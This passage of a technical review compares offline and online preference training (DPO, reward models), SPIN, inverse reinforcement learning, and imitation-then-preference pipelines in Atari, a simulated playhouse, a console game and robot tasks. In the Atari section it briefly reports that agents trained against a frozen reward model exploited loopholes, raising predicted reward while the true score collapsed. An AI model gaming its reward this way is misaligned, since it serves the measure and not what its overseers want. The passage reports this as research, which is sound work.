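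The two routes provably lead to the same policy if training always finds the exact optimum and the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policies imply. Both routes then choose the candidate that makes the recorded comparisons most likely, whether the candidates are described as rewards or as policies. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the model can represent the ideal policy.

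The researchers then tested this on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models. For offline training, they ran DPO on the recorded comparisons. For online training, they had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. The reward model was trained on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. Both DPO runs used the same settings and number of training steps, so only the training pairs differed.

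GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the online models' outputs more often. The online model's win rate stayed about 10 to 12 points ahead as the number of human comparisons varied. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human data. The model's score on the mathematical objective improved too, so the evidence for the gain didn't rest only on GPT-4o's judgments.

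Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations from earlier work.

| Proposed reason for the gap | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extra samples make a good policy easier to find | Nearly tripled the prompts used for online training | The win rate barely rose |
| Reward models make better use of varied comparisons | Took every pair from the SFT model, with GPT-4o choosing the winner | Online training still improved the offline DPO model |
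| Offline training holds the policy less firmly to the reference | Used the same penalty for both methods | The gap remained |

The last explanation is coverage. Song, Swamy and others proved in 2024 that offline methods need comparisons that cover more of the possible responses than online methods do, because a fixed dataset can't constrain the policy on responses it doesn't contain. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains the whole gap, partly because adding a KL penalty calculated on fresh samples doesn't make DPO perform as well as fully online methods.

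Another explanation is that reward models score unfamiliar responses more accurately. The researchers compared an ordinary reward model, which gives each response one score, with models that build the score from token probabilities, as DPO does. The ordinary model more often picked the response people preferred in held-out comparisons, and it was better at choosing the best of many new summaries. But all the models started from the same weights and learned from the same data, so it is unclear why the ordinary model learned more.

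Their own answer is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Similarly, you can recognise a good route through a maze if you know where the goal is and that walking through walls is forbidden, but to walk the route you need to know which way to turn at every square. If training finds simple rules with less data than complicated ones, a few comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning can then find the policy that the judge scores highest, so the two stages together search only among policies that are best for some simple reward.

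DPO also appears to learn a reward, but it has to express that reward through token probabilities. To choose the next token well, a model must account for everything that could follow. In the maze, DPO would have to learn all the turns directly from the comparisons.

One result supports the idea that summaries are easy to judge. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

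If the explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which need hardly any planning, and online training improved the offline model's win rate by about one point at most. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human-written summary. A judge that knew those summaries could copy them out, so judging would be no easier than writing. Online training gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

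Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other explanations. There are few sensible two-word summaries of a post, so a fixed set of comparisons probably covers most of them, and the coverage explanation also predicts a smaller gap. To score summaries accurately in the ROUGE-L test, the reward model would have to predict what one particular person wrote about each post. It may have done this poorly, in which case training on its scores was unlikely to help. Swamy and colleagues present their hypothesis as the one they failed to refute, not as proven. They expect the gap to be wider for agents that plan over many steps and to disappear with unlimited comparisons, but they tested neither prediction.

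### Learning from demonstrations without comparisons

If losing responses are useful, a developer who has only demonstrations could try to generate some. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SPIN.

1. Start with an SFT model and have it answer the prompts in the demonstration dataset.
2. Pair each demonstration with the model's own answer, and treat the demonstration as the winner.
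3. Train on these pairs with a loss like DPO's, using the model from step 1 as the reference.
4. Repeat with the new model.

Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a dataset of 200,000 dialogues, and reused 50,000 of them for SPIN. Further supervised training on UltraChat brought no improvement or made the model worse. SPIN raised the model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a group of six standard tests, from 58.1 to 63.2, and its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10. Its performance was comparable to that of a model trained with DPO on 62,000 additional comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human data, but Zeng and colleagues note that a commercial language model generated UltraChat, so the responses SPIN treated as preferred were also machine-written.

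SPIN stops improving the model when the demonstrations and the model's answers have the same distribution. Neither side of a pair then has any consistent feature that the other lacks, and the updates cancel on average. With unlimited data, the best policy in each round is proportional to

μ(y) · [ D(y) / μ(y) ]^(1/β),

where D is the demonstrator and μ is the previous model. If β is 1, this is simply D, the same target as in supervised fine-tuning. Whatever the value of β, a model that already matches D stays where it is. The demonstrator is therefore a ceiling, except where a low β makes the model overshoot.

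Swamy and colleagues found a closer link between SPIN and supervised fine-tuning. SPIN's usual loss flattens out once the model easily separates the two responses. With a linear loss and rejected responses drawn from the current model, the average update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning. The rejected responses contribute the average gradient of log π(y) over the model's own samples, which is always zero because the probabilities must sum to 1. SPIN's advantage must therefore come from the curved loss, from using an older model's samples, or from how training proceeds before it reaches the optimum.

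The gain from a preference stage may also be fragile. When Zeng and colleagues ran SPIN on a similar model, its MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 after one round, then fell to 3.29 after the next. They give no reason for the fall, but the training could have overshot. With β at 0.1, if the demonstrator writes a response twice as often as the model does, the formula multiplies that response's probability by about 1,000 before rescaling.

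Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations but learns a separate reward. Zeng and colleagues describe a version that alternates between training a reward model to score the demonstrations above the policy's latest answers and training the policy on that reward with the usual KL penalty. Starting from the same model as in their SPIN test, the policy scored 6.33 on MT-Bench after one round and 6.60 after two. The researchers expect a learned reward to help in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where the policy has no action to copy.

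The identity in Wang and colleagues' argument shows that this method has the same optimum as supervised fine-tuning when the reward is unrestricted. If it does better in practice, the likely explanation is the one Swamy and colleagues propose for comparisons, that a simple reward may take less data to learn than the demonstrator's whole policy. Zeng and colleagues also point to the quadratic growth of errors under behaviour cloning, but Foster and colleagues' results suggest that this argument is weaker when applied to language models.

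Alternately training a reward model and a policy takes a lot of compute. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier et al., 2024) shows that a form of inverse reinforcement learning can work on a fixed dataset, without new samples. Its loss is the ordinary log loss plus a penalty based on temporal differences, which are changes in a model's forecast of future reward from one step to the next.

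A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, and adding 5 to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged. Log loss therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. If we read the scores as forecasts of total future reward, however, their level matters, and the forecast at one token should be consistent with the forecast at the next. Penalizing inconsistency between these forecasts links successive positions, so that training takes the whole sequence into account. Wulfmeier and colleagues report clear advantages over ordinary fine-tuning, mainly in keeping the model's responses varied while it performs well on the task. Developers can adjust the strength of the penalty to trade simplicity for these gains.

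All these methods assume that the demonstration is better than what the model would have written. When that is false, SPIN and the alternating method train the model away from its own better answer. They also can't learn that one demonstration is better than another, because they treat every demonstration as the preferred answer.

Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback, a method from Zeng and colleagues, learns one reward from both demonstrations and comparisons. It treats demonstrations as preferred to the model's answers and adds ordinary human or machine comparisons to the same loss. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the combined model averaged 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for one trained on comparisons alone. Most of the difference came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%.

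## Imitation followed by preferences in games and robotics

Researchers trained agents on demonstrations and then on comparisons before applying this method to chatbots. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used it in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) to train agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. It is easier to see how the first stage limits the second in games and simulated robots, because an observer can watch where an agent goes and count how often it gets there.

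### Atari games and a simulated house

Each Atari agent first learned to copy an expert player. It then played on its own while a judge compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. A reward model learned from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, and reinforcement learning trained the agent to earn more reward from that model. The judge then compared clips from the improved agent, and the cycle repeated for up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs the judge was a program that looked up the true score, which made it easier to run many experiments.

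The imitation loss was a margin loss rather than log loss. It pushed the agent's value estimate for the expert's action above its estimate for every other action by a set margin. The loss still applied during reinforcement learning, so it also kept the agent's behaviour close to the demonstrations, much as a KL penalty keeps a chatbot close to its SFT model.

The combined method beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games according to the paper's abstract, and in eight according to its results section. The agents played better than people at Pong and Enduro. Comparisons alone achieved nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where trial and error rarely finds a reward. An agent stuck at the start of a game produces clips that are about equally bad, so comparing them yields little information. Demonstrations took the agent further into the game, where its clips differed more.

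In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues also treated every demonstration clip as better than the agent's early play, as SPIN later did for text. This helped in the three games that are hardest to explore but hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy.

Agents trained on human judgements were clearly worse than those trained on the program's judgements in three games, and better only in Beamrider. The human judges tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, and with the resulting reward model the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. When the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained new agents against it, the agents in three games found loopholes, so the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed. Such exploits didn't last when a judge kept comparing new clips, because the judge could mark them down as they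 appeared.

Comparing two clips of an agent is much harder when they show different requests in different rooms than when they show similar situations. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022) therefore had people compare moments within a single session. In each session, a person spent five minutes giving the agent instructions and asking it questions in a simulated 3D playhouse. The agent had first been trained by behaviour cloning on recordings of two people playing the same roles. Raters then watched recorded sessions and marked where the agent made progress or a mistake, leaving about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 sessions.

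The reward model assigns a utility U to each moment. When two moments are compared, the later one is preferred if a positive mark falls between them, and the earlier one if the mark is negative. The reward for a step is the change in utility, U(next moment) − U(this moment). Summed over a session, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving U(end) − U(start), so an agent gains nothing overall by repeatedly picking up a cup and dropping it.

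For reinforcement learning, Abramson and colleagues replayed the instructions from old sessions and let the agent give its own responses. The recorded person couldn't react to what the agent did, so the agent couldn't learn from answers to clarifying questions. As in the Atari work, they kept training on the imitation loss alongside the reward.

On instructions to put one object next to another, cloning stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The agent trained with both methods also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters on scripted tests. In live sessions with people, it succeeded 92% or 93% as often as a human in the same role (the paper gives both figures). Agents trained on the scripted tests' own rewards did well on those tests but struggled with real people, so the raters' marks evidently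 reflected something that the scripted rewards did not.

### The language-model pipeline in a console game

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in the Xbox game Bleeding Edge, following the same stages used to train chatbots. In the game, two teams of four fight across several islands. A player starts at one of four points on a small launch island and has to run to one of three jump pads, which throw the player onto the main island. The run takes a good player about ten seconds. Human players use all three pads, but the researchers wanted an agent that always chose a particular one.

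The agent received only the screen image, ten times a second, and used the same buttons and joysticks as a human player. Its policy was a transformer with 103 million parameters, built like GPT-2 but predicting controller inputs instead of tokens. The researchers divided each joystick axis into 11 positions, so every action was a choice from a fixed list and they could train the policy with log loss, as is done for language models.

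| Stage | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9,875 hours of recorded play | Reached some pad in 56% of runs |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad | Reached some pad in 89% of runs |
| Reward model | From 100 to about 500,000 comparisons | Over 90% accuracy from about 100 comparisons |
| Reinforcement learning, left pad | 9,600 runs | Reached the left pad consistently |
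| Reinforcement learning, right pad | 9,600 runs | Reached the right pad in about 40% of runs |

An agent pressing buttons at random never reached a pad, so the pretrained agent's 56% is a large improvement, though well below what a human player would manage. Jelley and colleagues suggest that part of the shortfall came from differences between the recordings and the test. The recordings featured all thirteen characters, while the test used only one. The agent also started the test without the few seconds of preceding play that it normally had as context.

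Pretraining still mattered after fine-tuning. An agent trained only on the 300 curated runs failed about 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for the pretrained one. The researchers noticed one reason when they watched the agents. All 300 runs went straight to a pad, so none showed what to do after missing it. When the pretrained agent missed and hit the wall behind, it often turned round and tried again, while the other agent kept running into the wall. The broad recordings apparently included examples of recovery that the curated ones lacked. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests one way to limit compounding error without the on-call expert that DAgger requires.

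To train the reward model, Jelley and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs by the fine-tuned agent and ranked them with a program. The program ranked runs that reached the desired pad highest, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher. A ranking of 1,000 runs yields 499,500 pairs. The smallest dataset had 100 pairs, which could come from only about 15 runs.

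The reward model used the fine-tuned agent's internal representation of each frame, which made it more accurate at every dataset size than the same model using random summaries of the image. The researchers estimate that a person could supply 100 comparisons in under an hour. However, the preferences were synthetic and contained no errors or inconsistencies. Ibarz and colleagues' results in Atari suggest that human judgements would be less efficient, particularly if a game designer cares about something vaguer than which pad the agent reaches.

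During reinforcement learning, each run received one score at the end, which raised or lowered the probability of all its actions together. This simple method, called REINFORCE, suits tasks in which only the complete run is judged. The researchers left out a KL penalty after testing one and finding it unnecessary, probably because they trained only the final layers of the network, which limited how far the policy could move.

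### Why the agent rarely went right

Reaching the right pad should have been about as hard as reaching the left, but Jelley and colleagues found a difference in the fine-tuned agent's runs. Those that reached the left pad had started fairly evenly from all four starting points. Of those that reached the right pad, only 1% had started from the two points on the right-hand side.

This leaves reinforcement learning with very few successes from right-hand starts to reinforce. If the agent reaches the right pad in 30% of its runs, it would do so from a right-hand start in about 0.3% of all runs, or 0.6% of the runs that begin there. Training updated the policy after every 16 runs, so such a success would occur about once in 20 updates. An agent that learned to go right from every left-hand start but from no right-hand start would succeed half the time, which fits the observed 40%.

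Supervised fine-tuning had made the agent's behaviour less varied, which its success rate didn't show. The 300 demonstrations were balanced by destination, but some combinations of start and destination could still be rare. As a check, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained agent, whose runs were more varied. The gap between left and right shrank, consistent with their explanation. But the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate, because it started with fewer successes of any kind.

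The narrow runs could also mislead a reward model. A model that used random summaries of the image became less accurate at judging right-pad runs as its training data grew, falling to about 20% on new comparisons, far below chance. Jelley and colleagues suspect it had learned to favour short runs from one starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right began. The model built on the agent's own features did not have this problem.

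To fix this, they added another round of cloning before reinforcement learning. They scored the 1,000 recorded runs with the reward model, kept the best 20%, and fine-tuned the agent on those. The agent then learned to reach the right pad almost every time within the same number of runs. It also became more efficient at going left.

This is the filtered cloning described earlier for text, used to prepare for reinforcement learning instead of replacing it. Its success here is surprising because, if about 300 of the 1,000 runs reached the right pad and 1% of those began on the right-hand side, only about three such runs were available to the filter. The cloned agent must have learned mostly from left-hand starts and generalised to other starts, perhaps by heading for the right pad whenever it came into view. A policy that stored a separate rule for each position couldn't have done this.

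### Asking for comparisons only near the clone

The console-game agent had to discover by trial and error which behaviours were worth comparing. A policy trained by behaviour cloning already gives some indication of which ones are. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) uses that information in an algorithm called BRIDGE, which comes with a guarantee.

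They assume that a fixed list of features summarises each trajectory, such as how often the agent visited each state. A trajectory's score is a weighted sum of its features, and a judge compares two trajectories according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner knows the features but not the weights. BRIDGE then works as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrator from n recorded trajectories using log loss, and use the same recordings to estimate the transition rule.
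2. For each candidate policy, calculate the Hellinger distance between its trajectories and the clone's. Discard the policy if the distance exceeds a set radius.
3. From the policies that remain, choose the two whose comparison would reduce uncertainty most. Run each one, and ask the judge which trajectory is better.
4. Update the estimated weights and transition rule. Discard any policy that another one now beats with confidence.
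5. Repeat from step 3.

The policies that survive step 2 form a ball around the clone. With S states, A actions and horizon H, its radius is

a/√n + (b/√n) · [ 1 + √( H · (1 + 2a/(γ√n)) ) ],

where a = √(4S · log(2A/δ)) and b = √(4S²A · log(2nH/δ)).

The term with a alone allows for errors in the clone. The rest allows for errors in the estimated transition rule, which can build up over the H steps of an episode. γ is the smallest nonzero probability, at any step, that the demonstrator visits a particular state and takes a particular action. A small γ widens the ball because the recordings contain few examples of the rarest situations. δ is the chance that the ball does not contain the demonstrator. Apart from slow logarithmic growth in b, quadrupling the number of demonstrations at least halves the radius.

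Macuglia and colleagues measure success by *regret*. In each of T rounds, they take the average of how far the two chosen policies fall short of the best policy, and add these shortfalls up. Leaving out constants and minor logarithms, the regret is at most

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √( T / (nγ) ).

The first term is the regret from learning what the judge prefers. Without demonstrations, it would grow roughly as √T. Demonstrations reduce it by leaving only policies with similar features, so running the wrong one adds little regret. For T = 100 rounds, the factor √log(1 + T/n) is 1.55 with n = 10 demonstrations, 0.83 with 100, and 0.10 with 10,000. The second term is the regret from not knowing the environment well, which is highest when the demonstrator rarely visits some situations.

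The algorithm was tested on four small problems, with a program again supplying the preferences from the true reward.

| Environment | Task | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| StarMDP | Move between five states for eight steps | 2 |
| Gridworld | Cross a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles in ten steps | 10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to a target | 20 |
| Ant | Make a simulated four-legged robot walk | 30 |

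In all four, BRIDGE had lower total regret than both the clone alone and an earlier method that learns from comparisons without a ball. But the choice of candidate policies limits what these results show. In Gridworld, the rival method had to search 1,000 policies, which were BRIDGE's shortlist of fewer than 50 plus random ones. For the two robots, the researchers created all the candidates by adding small or large amounts of noise to the clone's weights, so both methods started from the demonstrations. They also measured distance by average features instead of the Hellinger distance and didn't estimate the transition rule, so the robot results test the idea of searching near a clone but not the theorem.

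Even in Gridworld, the theorem's radius would have been far too large to use. Macuglia and colleagues scale the Hellinger distance so that it can't exceed 1, but with 16 states, five actions, ten steps, 1,000 demonstrations and a δ of 0.1, the formula gives a radius above 30, which would exclude no policies. Yet with 1,000 clean demonstrations, their filter kept only 8% of the policies, so it must have used a much smaller radius. In their experiments with the simulated arm, a large radius gave results close to those of the rival method, and one that was too small excluded the best policies.

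### When the demonstrator could be improved on

Under the regret bound, total regret falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate, partly because Macuglia and colleagues assume that the policy that produced the demonstrations is also the one the judge would score highest. They use the symbol π* for both. Under this assumption, a perfect clone of the demonstrator has nothing left to learn from comparisons.

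Cloning alone can have the better guarantee. Foster and colleagues proved that the clone of a deterministic demonstrator has a shortfall proportional to 1/n. A learner who ran that clone in every round and ignored the judge would have regret proportional to T/n. For 10,000 rounds and 1,000 demonstrations, T/n is 10, and the first term of BRIDGE's bound is about 155. The hidden constants differ, so we can't tell from these numbers which would do better in practice. But comparisons seem to improve the guarantee mainly when demonstrations are scarce, with n below about √T. The experiments used between 2 and 30 demonstrations, which is in or near that range.

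Suppose the demonstrator always takes a long route through a building, and a short route would be better. The policies that follow these two routes have no trajectories in common, so the Hellinger distance between them is 1. BRIDGE discards the short route as soon as the radius falls below 1, so the judge never evaluates it. More demonstrations make this exclusion more certain. A KL penalty is less strict, because a large enough reward can outweigh it for any route that the starting policy sometimes takes.

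BRIDGE can therefore correct copying mistakes, and may find a slightly better policy inside the ball, but its guarantee doesn't cover surpassing the demonstrator, which is a serious restriction for the applications that motivate it. Macuglia and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of the two-stage approach, but developers train chatbots on preferences partly to surpass the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues' agents also surpassed the human players in two games.

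One experiment varied the quality of the demonstrations in Gridworld by replacing some recorded actions with random ones. The table gives the share of policies left after filtering.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

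With clean demonstrations, the filter became much stronger as data accumulated. With 10% random actions, it stopped improving after 80 demonstrations, and with 20% it hardly worked at all. This failure is fairly safe because the judge can still choose from most of the policies. Random actions can't test for the effects of a consistent mistake, such as always taking the long route. That would be more dangerous because the recordings would look clean and the filter would narrow the choice to policies close to the wrong one.

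The bound also depends on γ, which is tiny in any task with many rare situations. Text is an extreme case because every distinct prefix is a separate state, so the second term would be enormous.

### Keeping variety in the clone

BRIDGE keeps the cloning stage unchanged and restricts the training that follows. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the cloning itself so that later training has enough variety. That later training uses a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure rather than comparisons, but it has the same coverage problem that Jelley and colleagues encountered.

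Suppose a state appears four times in the demonstrations, and the demonstrator, who has four actions available, goes left three times and straight on once. Ordinary cloning gives left a probability of 75%, straight on 25%, and the other two actions zero. But four examples are weak evidence that the demonstrator never takes those two actions. If the task requires one of them, practice with this policy will never reveal it, because the policy never takes either.

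Wagenmaker and colleagues instead ask what the demonstrator might plausibly do, given the recordings. If every way of behaving was equally likely beforehand, the average over the possibilities (the *posterior*) is

(times the action appears in this state + 1) / (times the state appears + number of actions).

| | Left | Straight on | Each unseen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen 4 times: ordinary clone | 75% | 25% | 0% |
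| Seen 4 times: posterior | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Seen 400 times: ordinary clone | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Seen 400 times: posterior | 74.5% | 25% | 0.25% |

The method mixes a small amount of the posterior into the ordinary clone. The posterior spreads its probability across actions in states with little data and nearly matches the clone in states with plenty. When the posterior has a weight of one tenth, each unseen action gets a probability of 1.25% in the first state and 0.025% in the second.

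Adding the same amount of random behaviour in every state would also give every action a chance of being tried, but it would make the policy worse in states where the clone is already reliable. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this uniform noise must be very small for the policy to perform as well as an ordinary clone, and smaller still as the number of demonstrations grows. Posterior cloning has a performance bound of the same order as an ordinary clone's. To try any action that the demonstrator takes fairly rarely, the policy needs only about A + H times as many attempts as the demonstrator, where A is the number of actions. The researchers also prove that no method with the same performance guarantee can reduce this factor much below A.

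Robots have continuous actions, so the researchers could not count how often each action occurs. Instead, they trained several simple predictors, each on a different random resampling of the demonstrations. Where the predictors disagree, the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain. The researchers added random noise to each recorded action in proportion to this disagreement, then cloned the altered actions with a diffusion model. Such a model generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point.

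The table shows success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks, first for the cloned policy and then after a best-of-n stage. In that stage, the robot made 2,000 practice attempts and learned from their success or failure to estimate the value of each action. It then sampled several actions at every step and chose the one with the highest estimated value.

| Task | Ordinary cloning | Same noise everywhere | Posterior cloning |
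|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 71.0% → 68.1% | 68.0% → 76.1% | 69.7% → 81.3% |
| Move a can | 43.1% → 76.9% | 42.3% → 82.4% | 44.7% → 84.5% |
| Fit a square nut | 17.9% → 54.4% | 17.8% → 54.2% | 18.1% → 56.8% |
| Average of 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2% → 36.3% | 20.9% → 47.6% | 23.5% → 63.4% |

Before practice, ordinary and posterior cloning did about equally well. After practice, posterior cloning did better, especially on the kitchen tasks, where one policy had to learn all 16. On two of the three single tasks, uniform noise produced much of the gain. Posterior cloning also helped with two other reinforcement learning methods, and on some tasks it reached a 75% success rate with about half as much practice.

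A varied policy could help by collecting more informative practice or by offering better actions to choose from at the end. To separate these two possible benefits, Wagenmaker and colleagues ran a further test on the lifting task, using one policy for practice and another for the final choice.

| Policy used for practice | Choosing among the ordinary clone's actions | Choosing among the posterior clone's actions |
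|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | 68.1% | 82.7% |
| Posterior clone | 29.4% | 81.3% |

The benefit came almost entirely from the final choice of actions. Practice with the varied policy did not help by itself, and it made results much worse when the final choice was limited to the ordinary clone's actions. This test covers one task and one training method, and practice may matter more for methods that update the policy during practice.

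Another experiment used a real robot arm and ten human demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary clone improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. When the task was picking up a banana, the ordinary clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the size of the posterior clone's advantage is uncertain, but its direction matches the simulations.

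Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest trying the method in the supervised stage of language-model training but haven't tested it there. The counting formula would not transfer directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a state that appears once, it gives the recorded token a probability of 2/32,001 and spreads the rest evenly over every other token, plausible or not. Mixing in only a tiny share of this posterior would preserve the clone's performance, but the method would then guarantee only that a useful token appears within tens of thousands of times as many attempts as the demonstrator would need. A version for text would need another way to tell which unseen tokens are plausible, such as measuring the disagreement between several fine-tuned models.
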